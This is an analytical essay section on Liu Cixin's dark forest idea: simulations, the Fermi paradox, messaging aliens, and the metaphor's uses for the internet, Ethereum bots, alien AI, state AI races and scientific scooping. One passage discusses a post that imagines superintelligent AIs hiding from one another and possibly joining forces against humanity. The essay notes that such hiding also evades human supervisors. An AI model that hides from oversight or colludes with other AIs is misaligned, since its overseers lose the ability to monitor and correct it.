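Ou's two simulations produced similar results for hiding but different results for striking. In the first, a hundred civilizations pass their habits on to successors, and selection determines which habits last. With 10% of civilizations hostile and strikes succeeding 70% of the time, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to 5% or less in all twelve runs. The share that struck whatever they found fell to 2% or less. Their strikes mostly killed neighbours that had not noticed them, and striking revealed the attacker.

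In the second simulation, civilizations grow, learn from what they see and calculate whether to strike. The non-hostile ones typically struck 36% of the civilizations they found. They struck 68% of those at least five times weaker than themselves, but only 1% of their equals. Removing the hostile civilizations made almost no difference, but raising the cost of a strike a hundredfold reduced the strike rate to 1%. This version comes closest to the novels, in which the strong destroy the young. However, Ou chose the settings and offers the simulations as illustrations rather than as evidence about the universe.

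### Whether anyone could hide

Noah Smith doubts that the forest is dark. Space is mostly transparent, so a civilization can look for others with telescopes instead of waiting for radio messages. He calculates that seeing centimetre-wide details on a planet ten light years away would take an instrument the size of Saturn's orbit, but large structures and powerful machines would be far easier to see. If the most advanced civilizations wanted to kill everybody else, they could inspect every star and do it. Humans in the novels survive until one of them sends a message, which suggests that other civilizations are not searching very thoroughly.

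The best reply is that light takes time to travel, so anyone more than a few hundred light years away still sees Earth as it was before industry. Humanity may be safe because its industry is so recent. This reply is only partly convincing, because oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilization that feared technological explosions would not wait for radio signals before attacking.

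Osmanov (2021), in *On the resolution of a weak Fermi paradox*, calculated that an existing telescope in Chile could detect large ring-shaped structures around stars anywhere in the galaxy. But their flickering might look like that of ordinary variable stars, so astronomers could have seen some without recognizing them. A civilization that wanted to be sure of hiding would have to avoid building such structures, which is hard to reconcile with the axiom that civilizations always expand.

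Smith also objects that if everybody is hiding, nobody is left to do the exterminating. A defender can answer that a few well-hidden killers would be enough, particularly if they fire from somewhere other than home. That is a fair answer, but it gives up what was new in Liu Cixin's version and returns to Brin's. Another problem is who would strike first. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses the survival, deterrence and first-contact games in the novels, and Dam notes that it treats the strike as a volunteer's dilemma. Every hunter benefits when somebody removes a threat, but only the one who fires bears the burden, so each has a reason to leave the job to another.

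### Whether there is anyone to hide from

As an answer to the Fermi paradox, the dark forest has to explain the silence of nearly every civilization. If the galaxy held a million civilizations and 99% hid successfully, ten thousand would still be visible. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) raised this objection to the idea that civilizations always destroy themselves, and said that deliberate concealment would also need an extremely reliable mechanism. The natural defence is that hunters kill any civilization that reveals itself, so the silence doesn't depend on every civilization choosing to hide, but then the hunters would have to be almost perfectly reliable.

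Sandberg and colleagues also argue that there is no paradox to explain. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life starts, using a single best guess for each. They illustrate the problem with this method using a made-up example in which nine unknown factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If all nine are set to the midpoint of 0.1, life arises at one star in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and is practically certain not to be empty. If each factor varies over its whole range, the galaxy is empty more than 21% of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make life extremely rare.

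They then did this with realistic ranges, especially for how easily life begins, which is extremely uncertain. Before accounting for the lack of any detected sign of other civilizations, they put the chance that humanity is alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for it raises these to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe, depending on which evidence one counts.

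A believer in the dark forest can fairly reject the top of those ranges, which rests on the absence of any sign that aliens have settled the galaxy. That absence proves little if aliens are hiding. But even without the silence as evidence, the original 52% remains. The dark forest might still be true, but the silence needs no special explanation.

### The dispute over sending signals

The argument bears on the dispute over whether to send messages to other stars. Astronomers sent one from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974, and projects such as Cosmic Call and Lone Signal have since aimed others at nearby stars. Opponents worry that somebody hostile will hear. A common reply is that aliens could already detect Earth, which is only partly true. According to estimates that Sandberg and colleagues collected, aliens could detect humanity's ordinary emissions from about 60 light years away, but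 they could detect a deliberate transmission from between 100 and 4,800 light years away.

Ou's results favour opponents of messaging, since hiding is the part of the argument that needs the weakest assumptions. Fear of a single hostile listener is reason enough to keep quiet, even without Liu Cixin's bleakest assumption, and critics of messaging had that fear before the novels appeared in English. The dark forest adds the claim that peaceful listeners would attack too, which is the part the models support least. But hiding looks best when avoiding extinction outweighs everything else, and people who value contact highly may not accept that.

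Ilan Fischer and Shacked Avrashi, psychologists at the University of Haifa, take a middle position. They used game theory to simulate different ways of communicating with aliens. As Kiona Smith reported in *This is What Game Theory Tells Us About Messaging Aliens*, they advise saying little at first, because the less aliens know about humans, the more likely they are to assume that humans think as they do, and so to cooperate.

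Liu Cixin favors caution about contact with aliens. In October 2026 *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, asked him about new guidelines from the International Academy of Astronautics against unauthorized replies to alien signals. In the Chinese text of the interview, he calls the guidelines common sense, like teaching children not to open the door to strangers, but doubts that anyone could enforce them, since a private reply would be hard to detect. He also thinks that aliens able to reach Earth might be so different that humans could not tell whether they were intelligent. Even so, the moment he would most like to witness is the appearance of another civilization that humans could communicate with.

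### What Liu Cixin claims for the idea

Liu Cixin claims much less for the dark forest than many of his readers do. In *The Worst of All Possible Universes* (2014), an essay Ken Liu translated for Tor's website, he calls science fiction a literature of possibilities and says that the trilogy shows the darkest one. The Canadian novelist Robert Sawyer had attributed this choice to China's history and contrasted it with his own optimism, as a Canadian, about meeting aliens. Liu Cixin disagreed, pointing out that aliens in twentieth-century Chinese science fiction were mostly kind and patient teachers. He added that humanity's position in the universe is more like that of Canada's indigenous peoples before Europeans came than that of modern Canada. He concluded that he had written about the worst of all possible universes in the hope that people would strive for the best of all possible Earths.

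In People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), the English version of the October interview, he says that the trilogy is popular fiction, meant above all to stun its readers. If he could go back twenty years, he might hesitate to include some of its darker themes, which were "narrative devices meant to engage readers". He says more clearly in the Chinese text than in the English that readers now take these devices to express real laws of cosmic sociology. With so many readers, he says, he sometimes feels that he has "lit a fire that now burns beyond my control".

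## Uses of the dark forest in debates about the internet and AI

In his May 2014 essay *The Worst of All Possible Universes*, translated by Ken Liu, Liu Cixin reported that Chinese internet entrepreneurs were discussing the "Dark Forest Theory" as a metaphor for the cut-throat competition among their companies. They used the attack that flattens the solar system in the same way. English readers could learn of the business metaphor fifteen months before Joel Martinsen's translation of *The Dark Forest* went on sale.

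Liu Cixin did not spell out the metaphor, but its parts are easy to infer. The hunters are large companies, a start-up exposes itself by having a product that visibly works, and the strike is a copy or a price war. Business lacks the darkness of the forest, however, because companies know who their rivals are. They can also buy one another or sign contracts that a court will enforce. Changkun Ou's derivation of the argument requires players who have no authority above them and no way to verify one another's intentions, and neither condition really holds in business. Most later borrowings also use the image without meeting all of the argument's conditions.

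### Retreat from the public internet

Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, wrote the best-known English version, *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, and emailed it to 500 people in May 2019. He argued that advertising, tracking, trolling and hype had made the open web predatory, and that people were retreating to newsletters, podcasts, group chats and invite-only message boards. There, they knew who was listening, and search engines did not index what they said. In his analogy, exposure means speaking where anyone can hear, and the strike is damage to one's reputation or peace of mind.

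Strickler changed the novel's argument more than he acknowledged. In his retelling, the animals in a forest keep quiet at night because predators are about. In the novel, those who hide are also hunters, who strike first at anyone they find. People who leave Twitter for a group chat don't attack the strangers who still post. Strickler kept the advice to hide, which is the stronger half of the argument, and dropped the first strike. He also used "dark forests" for the refuges themselves, so in his essay the phrase means both the danger and the shelter from it.

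Strickler also had doubts about hiding. He had taken social apps off his phone years earlier and was happier for it, but he compared people like himself to the hippies who turned to self-improvement in the 1970s and left power to their opponents. If many people abandon the big platforms, those who stay still have an enormous audience. Hiding therefore does public harm that a silent civilization in the novel does not.

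Other writers took up the idea within days, according to Metalabel, which set out to collect eight of the resulting essays. Venkatesh Rao called the private refuges the "cozyweb", and the designer Maggie Appleton drew them as burrows under the forest floor. In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Appleton returned to the subject in *The Dark Forest and Generative AI*. She expected language models to flood the web with competent, dull text until nobody could assume that a stranger online was human. People would then have to prove that they were not machines, which she called a reverse Turing test.

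Appleton suggested several ways to pass it, including local detail, original thinking, fresh slang and meeting in person. Some are now less reliable, because she assumed that a model could not consult outside sources or know about recent events, and models now search the web routinely. Meeting in person still works, though she pointed out that it is hardest for disabled people, carers and people in remote places.

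Appleton's version restores doubt about what the other party is, which Strickler's lacks. But two people can settle that doubt by meeting for coffee, and it does not keep growing as the chain of suspicion does. Her version also has little that resembles a strike, because generated text mostly makes writers harder to find without anyone targeting them.

Rao has since replaced the metaphor in *Dead Forest Theory*, from an AI-assisted part of his newsletter. He argued that private groups have drifted so far apart that they can no longer speak to one another in public, and that AI recycles the public writing they left behind. The new metaphor has no hunters and keeps little of Liu Cixin's argument. Rao also exaggerates how cut off AI is from private life, since people now type so many of their private thoughts into chatbots.

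The media theorist Bogna Konior used Strickler's title for separate work of her own, the pamphlet *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* (2020) and then a book in 2025. According to the pamphlet's description, people get lost online by communicating recklessly and exposing too much of themselves. In this account, communication itself is the danger, which is closer to the novel than Strickler's list of nuisances but makes the hunters harder to identify. In *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet, and two other books*, David Gauntlett wrote that he was "entranced" by the book but suspected that white supremacy would hide in plain sight in such a forest.

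The most thorough reply to the tech writers is Conffab's *against the dark forest* (2024). The essay accepts that the metaphor describes a common anxiety, and traces much of that anxiety to context collapse, in which words meant for one group reach another. But it objects that the metaphor leaves out the people who suffer most. Facebook, for example, contributed to ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, and at one point spent only 13% of its moderation resources on the more than 90% of its users who lived outside the United States and Canada. Retreat is also easiest for people with money and an established name, while newcomers need public networks to find work, readers or customers.

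The essayist's best point is that the big platforms are companies, run by people who chose how to design them, and that governments can regulate them or competitors replace them. In the novel, nobody can govern the hunters or change the conditions that make them dangerous. Someone who pictures the platforms as unstoppable aliens is likely to overlook this difference and see retreat as the only sensible response.

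### Bots on Ethereum

The metaphor fits cryptocurrency more closely. *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020), by Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos of the investment firm Paradigm, describes a failed attempt to rescue about $12,000 of somebody else's money. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that also runs programs. A user of Uniswap, an exchange built on Ethereum, had accidentally sent tokens to one of the exchange's programs. Anyone could withdraw them by calling a certain function, but nobody noticed for about eight hours.

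Collecting the money was the dangerous part because a transaction waits in a public queue, the mempool, before it takes effect, and bots monitor that queue. The most feared kind of bot copies any profitable transaction, substitutes its owner's address and gets the copy processed first.

The rescuers tried to disguise the withdrawal by writing a program that would make it only after a second program had activated the first. A bot that tested the withdrawal alone would see it fail. The activation and the withdrawal had to take effect in the same block, the batch in which Ethereum processes transactions. But the service that relayed the rescuers' transactions kept rejecting the withdrawal because it looked bound to fail. Under time pressure, the rescuers let the withdrawal go into a later block. Someone took the money within seconds of the withdrawal entering the queue.

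The hunters here are bots that look for pending transactions, copy them and try to get the copies processed first. As with Luo Ji's deterrent, revealing a target is enough to destroy it. But the bots' owners act for money, not out of fear, and they don't need to guess anyone's intentions. Engineers can also change the rules. Robinson and Konstantopoulos advised future rescuers to send a transaction privately to a miner, one of the operators who assembled the blocks at the time. They also praised two companies that were working on more general remedies. Paradigm had invested in both companies and in Uniswap.

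The phrase soon reached academic computer security. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (Ferreira Torres, Camino and State, 2021) studies this kind of queue-jumping.

### Alien AI

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé applied the dark forest to alien AI. He reasoned that if AI on Earth is heading for superintelligence and Earth is typical, any advanced civilization that humanity meets will probably be an AI. He gave two arguments for thinking it dangerous, the dark forest and the "Galactic Colonization Imperative". The second is that resources are finite and natural selection may favour civilizations that expand, so an alien AI would have reason to take Earth before humans spread out from it.

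Naudé supports the dark forest with two game trees. In one, Earth decides whether to broadcast, and aliens who hear it can reply, keep quiet or strike. In the other, aliens who have found Earth can strike or wait, and if they wait, Earth may strike them. Whoever strikes gains and the victim loses. Every other outcome is worth zero, including friendly contact. Strikes always succeed, use no resources and go unnoticed by anyone else. These payoffs guarantee that striking first is the best choice, because they give it no drawbacks. Naudé mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker's position but does not include this risk in the trees.

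The trees are also the same whether or not the aliens are machines. AI matters more to the method of attack. Naudé suggests that an alien AI could broadcast code that takes over any computer that downloads it, in which case listening would also expose a civilization to attack. He concedes that the argument may rest on attributing human habits to minds that evolution did not shape, and that such AIs might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another.

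Naudé concludes that humanity should develop AI faster, keep its economy growing until it can expand into the galaxy, and work harder on the Fermi paradox, perhaps keeping radio silence meanwhile. The call for faster AI development is the most contentious of these, and his own figures weaken the case for it. He cites one estimate that humanity will meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years, and another that there is an even chance of superintelligence by 2050. He also says that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values. Spending an extra century on that problem would use a tiny fraction of the 500 million years. A hidden hostile civilization might arrive sooner, but Naudé's advice on that danger is conflicting. He wants humanity to spread through the galaxy, but he also quotes a warning against looking like "a rapidly expansive civilization".

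### AI systems and the states that build them

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, cast AI systems as the hunters in the dark forest. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025), he argued against a single American project, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme, to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. He preferred a world with many such systems. Each would expect the others to attack if it became conspicuous, so it would avoid accumulating too many resources. Wenger found this somewhat reassuring, though he admitted that the systems might join forces against humanity.

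His post conflates two kinds of safety that work in opposite ways. Nuclear deterrence, which he also invokes, requires rivals who know about each other and can retaliate. A hunter in a dark forest is safe because nobody knows it is there. An AI that hides successfully therefore deters nobody, and it has also hidden from the people who are supposed to supervise it, which should worry them more than it reassures them. AI systems on one planet would also lack the distances that separate civilizations in the novel. They could exchange messages almost instantly and might be able to inspect one another's code, which would help them settle their doubts about each other or agree to share what they take.

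Unlike a superintelligent system, a state building one would struggle to hide what it was doing. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such a project would need enormous data centres, which rivals could easily observe. They also argue that it would look different from most civilian AI, and that inspectors could check for it without learning many other secrets. They allow that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

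Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and restraint a trust dilemma. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state therefore has reason to race only if it expects its rival to. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of holding back, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give states enough confidence to hold back. Secrecy could make things worse. If rivals can steal the research, they will keep up, and if they can't, they may attack the project before it succeeds.

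In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that states could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, through hacking or physical damage. To keep this deterrence stable, they want more transparency into data centres and clear warnings of how a conflict would escalate. Katzke and Futerman fear that the same threats would start a war.

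Neither proposal relies on the novel. Katzke and Futerman do not use Liu Cixin's term, and Hendrycks and colleagues named their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Both papers take seriously something like his technological explosion. But the target is visible and the two sides can talk, so they can do a good deal to shorten the chain of suspicion.

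Others still find the novel a useful guide to how states behave. A newsletter essay from July 2026 rewrote its axioms so that a state's primary need is security, security depends on ever more capable AI, and the key inputs to AI, such as chips, are scarce. A country that shares its models openly therefore risks helping a rival that gives nothing back. The essayist proposed that governments start cooperating through joint research on machine consciousness, where no country gains much by being first. The analogy explains fairly well why cooperation is hard, but its "strikes" are accusations and restrictions, and a state that suffers one can still negotiate afterward.

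### Unfinished work

In *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest* (2026), the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel applied the metaphor to ideas, arguing that AI has made life dangerous for scientists, mathematicians and writers whose unfinished work becomes known. He quoted Martinsen's passage about the armed hunters, then discussed a dispute that had broken out that week.

It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether they can break down and predict infinite speeds. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his own time, had spent about a year on this and related problems with the help of AI, building on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the equations can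 break down.

Buckmaster had published his account the day before. He said that he and Alpöge had reached a related result, for the Euler equations, on 15 August. On 3 September he heard that OpenAI had learned of their progress and was using the same approach. He knew of almost nobody else working on it, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career*. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer.

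OpenAI wrote in a post, which Willison linked to in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the pair. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that roughly 10,000 agents had worked on the problem, at a cost of millions of dollars. Sebastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by a quite different method. Howlett noted in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but Bubeck denied using their prompts, models or proof. OpenAI also said that it had accessed no specific user data but, according to The Rundown AI, left open whether de-identified usage data had improved its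 models.

The question about the drafts is unresolved, but Hoel's warning does not depend on it. Even by OpenAI's account, the company set thousands of agents to work after hearing only a rumour, and the agents had a proof within days. The hunters here are companies with a great deal of computing power, and a rumour that somebody is close to a result can be enough to expose them. Hoel added that Buckmaster and Alpöge had in a sense been hunting Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked in the open, until OpenAI "started hunting the hunters".

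Unlike a strike in the novel, being scooped takes away researchers' credit but leaves them free to work on something else. Publishing a finished result also protects them by showing who got there first, whereas a broadcast in the novel invites attack. Buckmaster and Alpöge responded to the threat by rushing out their related proofs. Researchers are vulnerable between having a promising idea and finishing the paper, and the risk has grown because a rival with enough AI agents can now get from one to the other in days.

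Hoel knew that scientists had always scooped one another and thought the dark forest metaphor needed a worse harm. His example was the mathematician Terence Tao's worry that open problems are a "non-renewable resource". AI can use up a problem with a correct proof from which mathematicians learn less than they would have from a human proof. That loss is serious, but it falls on the whole field and involves no suspicion between rivals, so it is more like overfishing than like Luo Ji's argument.

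Hoel borrows the word "wallfacing" in his subtitle from the characters who keep their plans in their heads. Mathematicians who work with a commercial AI model can't do that, because every draft passes through the computers of a company that may want to solve the same problem.
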